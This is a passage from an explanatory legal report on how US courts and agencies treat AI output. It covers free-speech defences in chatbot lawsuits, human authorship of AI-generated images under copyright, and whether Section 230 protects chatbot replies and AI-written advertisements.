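Three youth and AI-safety groups, Encode, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance, filed a supporting brief that O'Shea also quotes. They described a language model as a system that repeatedly picks a likely next word. They said it will finish "Today, I walked my…" with "dog" sooner than "iguana" because people write about walking dogs more often, and that it does this without knowing what a dog is. The description of word prediction is fair, but the claim about understanding is a risky basis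 for a constitutional rule, because researchers dispute it and the systems keep changing. Garcia's point about intent can stand without that claim, because even a machine that fully understood what a dog is would not be a person with First Amendment rights.

Garcia's lawyers also relied on *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, in which the owners of Blackie, a talking cat, objected to buying a business licence. In a footnote, the judges joked that the owners had no need to assert Blackie's rights for him, since "Blackie can clearly speak for himself". The joke refers to a real rule that people normally sue only over their own rights. Character Technologies was also relying on someone else's rights, those of its users. But the company rightly objected to the comparison, because nobody in *Miles* had claimed that the people of Augusta had a right to hear the cat.

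### What Judge Conway decided

Conway agreed with the company that it could assert its users' First Amendment rights. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open.

She wanted the company to show how a chatbot resembled protected media, and its analogies did not persuade her. According to Courthouse News, her order said the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". To decide whether the words were expressive, she turned to a Supreme Court case about social media.

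*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion and wrote separately about the cases it left open. She reasoned that if a platform's owners tell an algorithm to delete posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out their choice. She then asked, without answering, whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when the owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool, tell it to remove whatever is "hateful", and leave a language model to work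 out what that means.

Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool in Barrett's concurrence. She gave no further reasoning, and a concurrence by one justice is not binding.

Some accounts overstated the result. The Courthouse News headline reported that the judge had ruled chatbots are not protected, and one of Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, called it the first ruling that "AI chat is not speech". The company's spokesperson said more accurately that the judge was not ready to rule on all its arguments, and the Associated Press (2025) qualified its report with "at least for now". The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades. The case settled before any appeals court took up the question.

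Arguments about the order often conflate three separate questions: whether a chatbot's output is speech, whose speech it is, and whether protecting it would defeat a given lawsuit. A judge could hold that the Characters' messages were speech and still let Garcia sue.

### Whether the output is speech

Goldman thought the question hardly worth asking, because stringing words together is speech. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, noted that Conway herself referred to the "ideas or expressions" within the app when she addressed the product claims. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Bambauer also argued against the idea that output loses protection because a system gives each user what that user wants. Disney may make a superhero film purely to give audiences what they will pay for, but the film is still speech.

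Calvert argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that *Brown* already covers chatbots, since they use characters and dialogue as games do. He thought Conway had misapplied Barrett's concurrence, which was about sorting and deleting other people's posts, because a chatbot produces new words. This is a good objection to Conway's use of the concurrence, but it does not settle the matter in the company's favour. A writer usually composed the characters' lines in a video game, and Conway wanted the company to address that difference.

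The opposing case can accept that the output consists of words. It holds that the First Amendment protects communication between people, and that a chatbot's sentence communicates nothing that anyone meant. If lichen on a rock happened to spell an insult, a town that scrubbed it off would not be censoring anyone. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* supports this view by citing a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who wrote that such text is not "grounded in communicative intent". The comparison with lichen has an obvious weakness, though, because companies build chatbots to produce meaningful replies and people ask for those replies.

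*Moody* does not resolve whether AI output is speech. Every post the platforms arranged had a human author, so the justices had no reason to ask whether the posts themselves were speech. Justice Barrett asked whether anybody had made a choice, which bears more on whose speech it would be than on whether it is speech.

### Whose speech it would be

Salib (2024) argues that AI output is not protected speech and groups his opponents by whose speech they think it is. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton write that nothing in existing law "rules out" rights for a sufficiently complex AI itself. Few people rely on that argument, and Conway rejected it in a footnote. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the output to the programmers.

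Bartholdi's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the group TechFreedom, uses *Moody* to develop the programmers' claim. It argues that AI companies make editorial choices, like a platform's moderation rules, when they select training data, set objectives and shape guardrails. Barrett's hypothetical is a real obstacle to this argument, though more so for some outputs than for others. If a company instructs its chatbot never to endorse a political candidate, the chatbot's refusal to do so carries out a human decision. But when a Character tells one boy to come home to her, it is hard to identify anyone at the company who chose to say that.

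Users can also be the speakers. FIRE compares AI output to expression made with "any other tool". Companies more often use the tool label to shift blame to customers, but here it supports a claim to free speech protection. Someone who has a chatbot draft a letter to a newspaper is speaking through the letter. On Character.AI, a user who wrote a Character's name, description and definition could claim some authorship of the Character. EFF, the digital-rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology told Conway that output can reflect choices by both makers and users. But when a boy receives a message he did not write or want, it seems odd to call it his speech.

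In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) accept that AI programs have no rights of their own. They think the makers' rights may protect the output, but expect users' rights to listen and to speak to matter more. As Calvert pointed out, a reader's right does not depend on whether a company made an editorial choice, so Barrett's question does not matter under this theory.

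The main argument for listeners' rights uses the example of a hypothetical Florida law banning ChatGPT from criticising the governor. Bambauer regards such a law as obviously unconstitutional, and nearly everyone would agree. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gave a similar example, a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. If chatbot output has no constitutional protection, it is hard to say why either law would be unconstitutional.

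Readers have rights, so those who require human intent cannot answer this just by saying that a machine has none. They could argue that a ban on criticism is unconstitutional because of the government's motive, even if the banned text is not itself protected. The Supreme Court held in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) that a city may not pick among viewpoints even when it punishes insults that the First Amendment does not otherwise protect. Courts might extend that rule to machine text without protecting everything a chatbot produces against every claim for damages. No court has yet done so for a chatbot, and the listeners' argument rests on older and firmer cases.

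### Whether protection would defeat this claim

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that calling something speech does not stop it from also being "incitement or threats or sexual exploitation". Some states make it a crime to urge someone to kill themselves. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend by text and telephone to end his life, and rejected her free-speech defence. Because her words were aimed at one vulnerable person, her case is a closer comparison for a companion chatbot than a record sold to the public is.

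Under the company's theory, the same sentence could have more protection coming from a chatbot than from a person. Incitement depends on what the speaker intended, and threats depend on what the speaker knew or disregarded. If a chatbot has no state of mind, its messages could never meet either test. This may be the strongest form of the complaint by Garcia's lawyers that the company could not "have it both ways". To avoid giving chatbots more protection, a judge who accepted listeners' rights would have to look to the company's own knowledge and intent, or create a new exception.

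Eugene Volokh, who wrote the 2023 article with two others, told Bloomberg Law that most great literature is emotionally manipulative and that *Romeo and Juliet* makes teenage suicide romantic. He worries that jurors could find such a portrayal unreasonable because a tiny fraction of the audience acted on it. His example is persuasive for works addressed to everyone, but less so for a program that adjusts to the state of one reader. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), Volokh accepts that AI output remains subject to the existing exceptions to First Amendment protection, including defamation.

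Claims about design might also survive First Amendment protection. Bambauer criticised Conway's views on speech, but thought that Conway had avoided the usual First Amendment defences by limiting the product claims to features such as the missing age check. Goldman disagreed, because he regards an app's design as part of its maker's expression. He also wrote that the First Amendment "categorically" ruled out compulsory age checks online. Five weeks later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. The decision concerned sexual material that is obscene for minors, so it does not settle the rule for chatbots, but it does show that the First Amendment allows some compulsory age checks online.

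Judges have disagreed about whether the First Amendment protects design features. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a suit claiming that the game platform Roblox was addictive, a judge in Illinois held that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". Goldman faulted Conway for not discussing the case. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies over SB 976, California's law on personalised feeds for children. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), an angry commentary, says the court's position protects platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it. Barrett had suggested a similar distinction in *Moody*. If the distinction holds up on appeal, companies will find it harder to defend features that keep users engaged by predicting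 what they want.

### xAI and the Colorado law

Character Technologies avoided calling its chatbots' words its own. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took nearly the opposite position in a federal lawsuit against Colorado on April 9, 2026. The suit challenged SB 24-205, a 2024 law that required developers and users of AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI called developing a model an "expressive act". It said the law would force it to change Grok's training data and its system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, to match the state's views on fairness and race. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that xAI also described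 Grok's output as expressive.

xAI cited *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which Colorado had lost to a designer who did not want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. Relying on these, it asked for strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. It also raised its users' speech rights, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

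In one respect xAI had a stronger argument than Character Technologies, because it could point to particular things its own employees had written or selected, which is what Barrett was looking for. But the argument fits Grok's political opinions much better than it fits the AI systems the law dealt with, which help decide who gets a loan or a job. If a bank uses a model to score applicants, the score is a step in the bank's decision, and a state can forbid the bank to discriminate without censoring anyone.

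No judge has ruled on any of this. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27. On May 14 the state repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* likens the replacement bill to an earlier proposal built around transparency and notice. It also explains that the lawsuit survived the repeal because the two sides had agreed that xAI would ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, whether those rules implemented the original law or a replacement.

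Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for October 26, and that enforcement was still on hold in early October. The change of law probably weakens xAI's position, because courts tend to be more lenient toward a law that makes a business disclose plain facts than toward one that makes it change what it says.

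In a second suit, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate body parts to a person's picture. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI argued that it restricted speech based on its content. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether the speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

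The next ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words may also come from Florida. OpenAI has raised that defence in the widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting, and she was contesting it in October. Unlike Garcia, she alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack. That difference could matter because it makes the dispute more like the one over the contract killers' manual than the one over Osbourne's song. However, the manual's publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals, while OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

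## Tool or author: who owns what AI makes

The author of a work usually owns it and can stop others from copying it, so people in copyright disputes are keen to say who the author is, while a company sued over a chatbot's messages has good reason not to say whose words they were. A company that calls its system a tool is often trying to shift blame to the customer, but an artist who calls an image generator a tool is claiming credit for the picture. If a judge agrees with the artist, the artist may be the author. If the judge finds that the machine made the expressive choices, the ones that turn an idea into a particular picture or sentence, US law recognises no author and anyone may copy the result.

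In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court considered whether a photograph could have an author when a camera had formed the image. The justices held that it could, because the photographer had posed his sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. They defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". Both sides in disputes over AI authorship now cite the decision.

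### Thaler's machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert(ain)*, he listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Office refused because no human had made the picture.

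In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later case, summarises the court's reasoning. The judges thought that several provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if the author is human. The Act generally protects a work for the author's life plus 70 years, gives certain rights to the author's widow, widower or children, and requires applicants to state the author's nationality or domicile. Other appeals courts had already rejected a monkey's copyright suit and a claim to copyright in a wildflower garden.

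Thaler objected that requiring a human author would leave everything made with AI unprotected. Judge Patricia Millett disagreed, writing that the author only has to be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship*). That could be the engineer, the firm running the system or the customer, who may have no connection to one another. She did not have to choose among them because Thaler had not claimed any human contribution. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) notes that the court expressly left open how much human direction is enough.

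On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The denial leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the justices endorsed it.

### How the Copyright Office decides

The U.S. Copyright Office's test goes back to 1965, when its head asked whether a computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or whether a machine had conceived and executed the creative elements of a work. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that January after it received more than 10,000 public comments, the Office applied the same distinction to generative AI and concluded that Congress did not need to change the law. In its notice announcing the report, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office said that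 copyright can protect AI output only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

Prompts alone do not meet this standard. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and the Office regards a prompt as a statement of ideas. Courts had already drawn a similar line between people who work together. In one case, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code. In another, a man who had a printing firm combine a series of maps could be an author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer only had to transcribe it. In the Office's view, someone who prompts an image generator is like the woman in the software case.

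The Office gave the example of a prompt for a picture of a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, by a group representing copyright owners, lists details the prompt left out, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression. The picture also included a human hand that made no sense. The Office concluded that the person who wrote the prompt had not controlled how the system turned it into an image. It also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times changes this.

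The Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology", a phrase quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). It also accepted that people can own parts of what they make with AI, such as their own drawing or text that remains visible in the output, or their creative editing or arrangement of outputs.

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, by trial and error over "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. When the US Copyright Office learned how the pictures had been made, it began cancelling the book's registration, then issued a new one covering the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the images and words. The new registration excluded the individual images, although the Office accepted that Kashtanova's own edits to a picture could qualify. Another publisher could presumably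 copy an unedited picture from the book, but could not reprint its pages.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen wants broader copyright protection than Kashtanova received. In 2022 he used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a state art competition, and applied to register the whole image with himself as sole author. His application did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned of it because the prize had made national news.

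Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced a grid of four images. He picked one, had the program generate variations on it and chose again. He then retouched the result in Photoshop and increased its resolution with other software. He would not disclose the prompts because he thought that might be like "explaining a magic trick". The Office agreed that he had added some creative work and offered to register that part if he disclaimed the rest. He refused, and in September 2024 he sued in federal court in Colorado.

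Allen's motion for judgment presents Midjourney as a tool, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (August 2025). He compares it to a camera, which also produces results its user did not plan. A photographer who presses the shutter at a lucky moment can still own the picture, so Allen accuses the Copyright Office of holding AI users to a stricter standard. He also relies on a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the judges remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could "adopt" the accidental change and copyright it.

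The government answers that the remark was about a person's own slip and was not part of the ruling. It also doesn't think the number of prompts helps Allen, because copyright does not reward effort, and someone who has to try hundreds of times probably isn't controlling the result. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. A prompt for an owl-shaped pitcher with a pale green glaze produced twelve pitchers with different shapes and eyes. The government compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, rejects several attempts and accepts one.

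The government has a good answer to Allen's comparison with photography, because a photographer does not own everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not extend to the piggyback pose, the clothes or the church behind them. If Allen is like a photographer, he should own only what reflects his choices, which is close to what the Office offered him. But a photographer normally registers the whole picture without disclaiming elements such as the church, so Allen's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit.

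The collector comparison is weaker than it looks because a commissioned painting still has an author, the painter, and so belongs to somebody. If Allen is not the author of Midjourney's image, nobody is. The government can reply that the law has never given every attractive thing an owner, which is why the wildflower garden had none. That is a reason to leave the image unowned, but it does not show that Allen contributed as little as a collector does.

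The evidence about unpredictability is already becoming outdated. In a footnote, the government accepts that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, some of which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The record contained no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. A user who tells a newer model to move one figure to the left and darken the sky, and gets exactly that, has a much stronger claim to have determined those elements. It would still be possible to argue that a prompt is only an instruction, but it would be harder to distinguish such instructions from a photographer's choices about pose and light.

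Both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December. Even if Allen wins, he may not get his certificate, because the usual remedy in a challenge to an agency's decision would be an order telling the Office to reconsider. In the meantime, the uncertainty affects businesses. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes a French company, Mementum Lab, that asked the owner of a popular Roblox game to negotiate a licence for Tung Tung Sahur, an AI-generated character. If the character has no human author, the company may have nothing to license under US copyright law.

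Another applicant, Ankit Sahni, may have a stronger case than Allen. He photographed a sunset over a building and told AI software to render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. He sued in California in May 2026, after the Office had refused several times to register the result. According to IP & Media Law Updates, it is unclear exactly what the Office would ask him to disclaim. Although the Office could reply that the software produced the brushwork, Sahni's photograph is visible in the final image, and this kind of contribution can count under the 2025 report.

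### China and the United Kingdom

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), by contrast, the Beijing Internet Court treated an image generator as a tool of the person who used it, and so recognised the user as the author of the resulting picture. Allen is asking the Colorado court for much the same result. A person who writes prompts and picks among the outputs could therefore own a picture in Beijing that the US Copyright Office would treat as unowned.

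British law has a third answer, which Parliament adopted in 1988. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and it names as author whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for the work to be created. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* explains that with generative AI this will usually be whoever enters the prompt. Under this rule, Thaler could have conceded that his machine worked alone and still had a claim as the person who arranged for it to do so, without proving any creativity of his own.

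The British rule may not last. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the UK Government found little evidence that people use the protection or that it encourages creativity. According to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, the government plans to keep monitoring the protection and proposes to remove it if no evidence of its value appears. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes removal as the government's preferred approach for wholly computer-generated works. Removal would bring Britain closer to the American position on pictures like Thaler's, but would leave open how much a person must do before a work stops being wholly computer-generated.

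### Owning a picture that does harm

Claiming to be the author of an output may make it harder to disown later. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of his neighbour taking a bribe, registers the copyright in the United States and sells prints. The neighbour sues him for defamation, and he replies that he typed a vague request and the software supplied the neighbour's face. The neighbour's lawyer would want to show the jury the registration certificate, which creates a legal presumption that the person it names as author created the copyrightable material. Allen's argument about adoption would weaken the man's defence further, because under it even the details he never planned would be his.

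He would still have a defence. The presumption is part of copyright law, and owning a picture does not prove that he knew it was false or was careless about its truth. A judge might also decide that "author" means something different in a defamation suit than in a copyright application. *Thaler* and *Allen* do not help answer this, because both concern only whether the Office had to register a picture. The Office left the question of who is liable to a later part of its study.

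A company applying to register copyright in its chatbot's replies would have to name an author. In Florida, Character Technologies could defend its chatbots' messages without saying whose words they were, by relying on its users' right to hear them. Copyright law has no equivalent to that argument.

Denying authorship would do little to protect a defendant. Someone who posts a defamatory picture that another person drew can still be liable for posting it. Megan Garcia's claims over the missing age checks also did not depend on who had written the Characters' messages. So if the Copyright Office is right that Midjourney determined the expression in Allen's image, a user who makes a harmful picture the same way has no copyright in it but may still be liable for the harm.

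## Section 230: other people's content or the company's own

Anyone who posts defamatory material can be liable for it, but in the United States, Section 230 makes a large exception for online services. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit traced the law to earlier court decisions that held services liable for offensive posts they had missed after voluntarily removing others. These decisions made it safer for a service to remove nothing, and Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to change that.

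### The text and its three-part test

Section 230's main provision bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service", a term that covers websites, apps and search engines, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Under the three-part test judges have drawn from this, the provision protects a defendant if it provides or uses such a service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material, and the material comes from someone else.

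A company that runs a chatbot online should easily pass the first part of the test. The second part depends on what the plaintiff thinks the company should have done. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 bars a claim if the duty it rests on would require the company to monitor other people's content. A claim over a missing age check may therefore survive without the court deciding who wrote the chatbot's messages.

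Most of the argument about AI concerns the third part. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", one post can have two providers. If a customer and a company produce a post together, the company is also a provider and cannot claim immunity by attributing the post to the customer.

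The law leaves federal criminal law and intellectual property law alone, so it has no bearing on whether an image generator infringes copyright.

### Roommates.com and neutral tools

Almost everything on a website passes through software that its owner chose, so a very literal reading of "in part" would leave few services with any protection. The Ninth Circuit sought a narrower reading in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. According to EFF, it required users to pick from set answers about the sex, sexual orientation and family status they preferred in a roommate, allegedly in breach of housing discrimination law. The court held that the site had helped develop those answers by requiring them, but that it was still protected for what users wrote in an open comment box.

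The court's test was whether the site "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The judges contrasted an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's post, which makes it no less lawful, with one who deletes the word "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork". The second editor turns an innocent message into a libel and is responsible for it.

Under Section 230, a site does not lose its protection by offering a "neutral tool", meaning a feature such as a comment box that users can use for lawful or unlawful purposes. Calling its system a tool therefore helps a company, as long as the judge agrees that the tool is neutral. In a product liability suit, the same label weakens the company's defense because it makes the system sound like a product.

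Whether content counts as the company's own under Section 230 depends on what the company did with it. In *U.S. v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit considered an online store for software that changes how a car runs, including software that defeats emissions controls. The government alleged that the store's operators had worked with makers of the defeat software before launch, and the court held that this allegation was enough to deny them Section 230 protection at that stage of the case. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible.

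Losing Section 230 protection only means that a company has to defend the claim on its merits. Roommates.com did so and eventually won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing law did not cover a person's choice of roommate.

### One answer in three versions

Suppose a review site adds a chatbot, and a visitor asks it whether Dana Pike, a local roofer, is honest. Pike is honest, and she sues over the chatbot's reply.

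Suppose a site's chatbot quotes a customer's post that says, "She took my deposit and vanished." Section 230 should protect the site, because the customer wrote the accusation and picking a relevant post is what a search engine does. That protection should not cover a misquotation, because the customer did not write the altered words.

In the second version, the chatbot reads 40 posts and replies that "customers say Pike keeps their deposits". A judge would have to compare the summary with the posts. If several customers had accused Pike of keeping deposits, the accusation came from them, and the site has a fair claim to protection for condensing it. If they had complained only that refunds were slow, the chatbot added the accusation, much like the editor who deleted "not". Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to platforms, warns that courts may consider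 any summary of user reviews to be new content. Techdirt reported that a Munich court, applying German law, has already held that Google's AI Overviews are Google's own content.

In the third version, the chatbot replies that Pike "was convicted of fraud in 2019", but no post mentions a conviction. The site could argue that the sentence came from the training data or the visitor's question. However, nobody had supplied this accusation before the chatbot produced it, so the site has no other provider to attribute it to.

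Real answers often mix all three, so a court may have to assess them sentence by sentence. That is feasible when the system looks up particular posts and keeps a record of them. If a model answers from its training alone, the company may be unable to show where a sentence came from. Crowell & Moring advises platforms to label AI output and document it before anyone sues.

### Moderation, advertisements and feeds

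In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in northern California held that X, formerly Twitter, could use generative AI to moderate content without losing Section 230 protection. According to Crowell & Moring, the court found no authority for the opposite view. The result fits the *Roommates.com* test, because software that decides whether a post stays up does not write it.

Platforms have had a harder time using Section 230 against claims over advertisements. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over advertisements in which scammers used his image to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta "drives and ultimately determines" how the finished advertisements look, partly through generative AI that adjusts them to the audience. In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts let the case proceed.

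*Bouck v. Meta* followed in March 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money on shares in a Chinese company that scammers promoted through Facebook and Instagram ads. One set of ads, with at least 86 variations, used the likeness of Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the order by Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also presiding over the federal murder-suicide case against OpenAI.

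The plaintiffs pointed to three Meta features. Flexible Format picks the images and layout that Meta predicts will do best. Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures and text into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write text and make images. Meta called the features neutral and said that the scammers alone had provided the offending content.

Seeborg was not persuaded. He drew on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". It produced versions of that, along with lines the journalist had not suggested, including a promise of steady weekly income from "our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the feature would not have produced such language without the scammers' prompting, but called the language "still the creation of Meta". According to the Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance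 to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), Section 230 lets a service structure its users' information but does not protect the service for creating information.

Meta also argued that it had not known the advertisements were fraudulent, since it relied heavily on automated systems to review them. Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to give the job to software. If companies could plead ignorance whenever they automated a task, they would have a strong incentive to automate their checks. But Goldman and Tushnet both thought Seeborg had moved too fast. Software can approve an advertisement that any person would find absurd, without anyone at Meta seeing it.

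Judges Pitts and Seeborg held only that the plaintiffs had raised a factual dispute about how much Meta contributed to the advertisements, which they left to be resolved on the evidence. Neither decided that Meta had created the advertisements. The law firm Katten adds in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that *Bouck* does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

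The plaintiffs in *Bouck* got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta itself made false statements to people who then bought shares. But a federal statute bars many group lawsuits of that kind under state law, so Seeborg dismissed the case on June 11, before any evidence was presented. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this a "switcheroo", in which the argument that gets past Section 230 also defeats the claim. A second judge dismissed two similar cases in July. Meta has so far paid these investors nothing.

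On the same day as his first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of scam. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, not that its AI helped write them. Seeborg held that the targeting tools were neutral and that Section 230 applied. A plaintiff's lawyer can therefore change the result by choosing which feature to challenge, if the facts support the claim.

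The Third Circuit takes a different view of feeds. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her 10-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's feed had recommended to the girl. TikTok claimed protection under Section 230 because other people had made the videos. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had recently said that a platform expresses itself by selecting and arranging posts. They reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's expression, it is also TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. They suggested that the result might be different for a video the girl had searched for.

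The Second and Ninth Circuits had held in 2019 that Section 230 protected recommendations, so the result may depend on where someone sues. *Anderson v. TikTok* is also harder to reconcile with the statute's text than those rulings, because a video's author does not change when an algorithm recommends it. The *Anderson* judges could reply that the mother was suing over the recommendation, which only TikTok had made.

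### Whether a chatbot qualifies

The case for protecting chatbots starts with the statute's coverage of providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". On this view, a chatbot digests an enormous amount of other people's writing and arranges it in response to a user's request. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Beatrice Nolan (2025) in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, said that some courts excuse companies whose algorithms treat all user input in the same "content neutral" way. A company could argue that its language model treats user input this way too.

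A company whose software passes the first part of the test because it digests content must still satisfy the third part by showing that the harmful point was already in the material digested, and that another provider supplied that material. Showing that the model learned from other people's text is not enough. Novelists also learn to write from other people's books, but nobody thinks the earlier authors provided the new novel.

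The user's prompt sometimes gives the company a better argument. If someone tells a chatbot to write that his neighbour is a thief, the accusation is his, and the chatbot has done little more than phrase it. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. But most people suing over chatbots say the harmful part was not in the prompt. Goldman has suggested that courts might come to see the model and the user as co-creators. That would not protect the company, since a company responsible "in part" for content still counts as its provider.

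Brown also raises the possibility that the chatbot itself is the other "information content provider". The company would then be hosting the chatbot's speech, as Facebook hosts its users' posts. Eugene Volokh points out that a person libelled by the chatbot would then have nobody to sue. Miers rejects the idea too, because developers control these systems closely and the output reflects their choices.

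The opposing argument is that the words are not someone else's, because the company runs the system that composes them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that Section 230 protection often still applies when AI extracts quotations or links, as a search engine does. She thought a chatbot's newly generated replies looked far more like "authored speech".

The two men who wrote Section 230 agree with her. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, wrote in a retrospective, Cox (2022), that the law's basic principle is to hold people who create illegal content responsible for it. The next year he told the *Washington Post* that when ChatGPT creates the content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Ron Wyden, his Democratic co-author and now a senator, said the same year that the law should not protect tools such as ChatGPT. Their opinions carry some weight, but judges interpret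 the words Congress enacted, and two members cannot speak for the rest nearly 30 years later.

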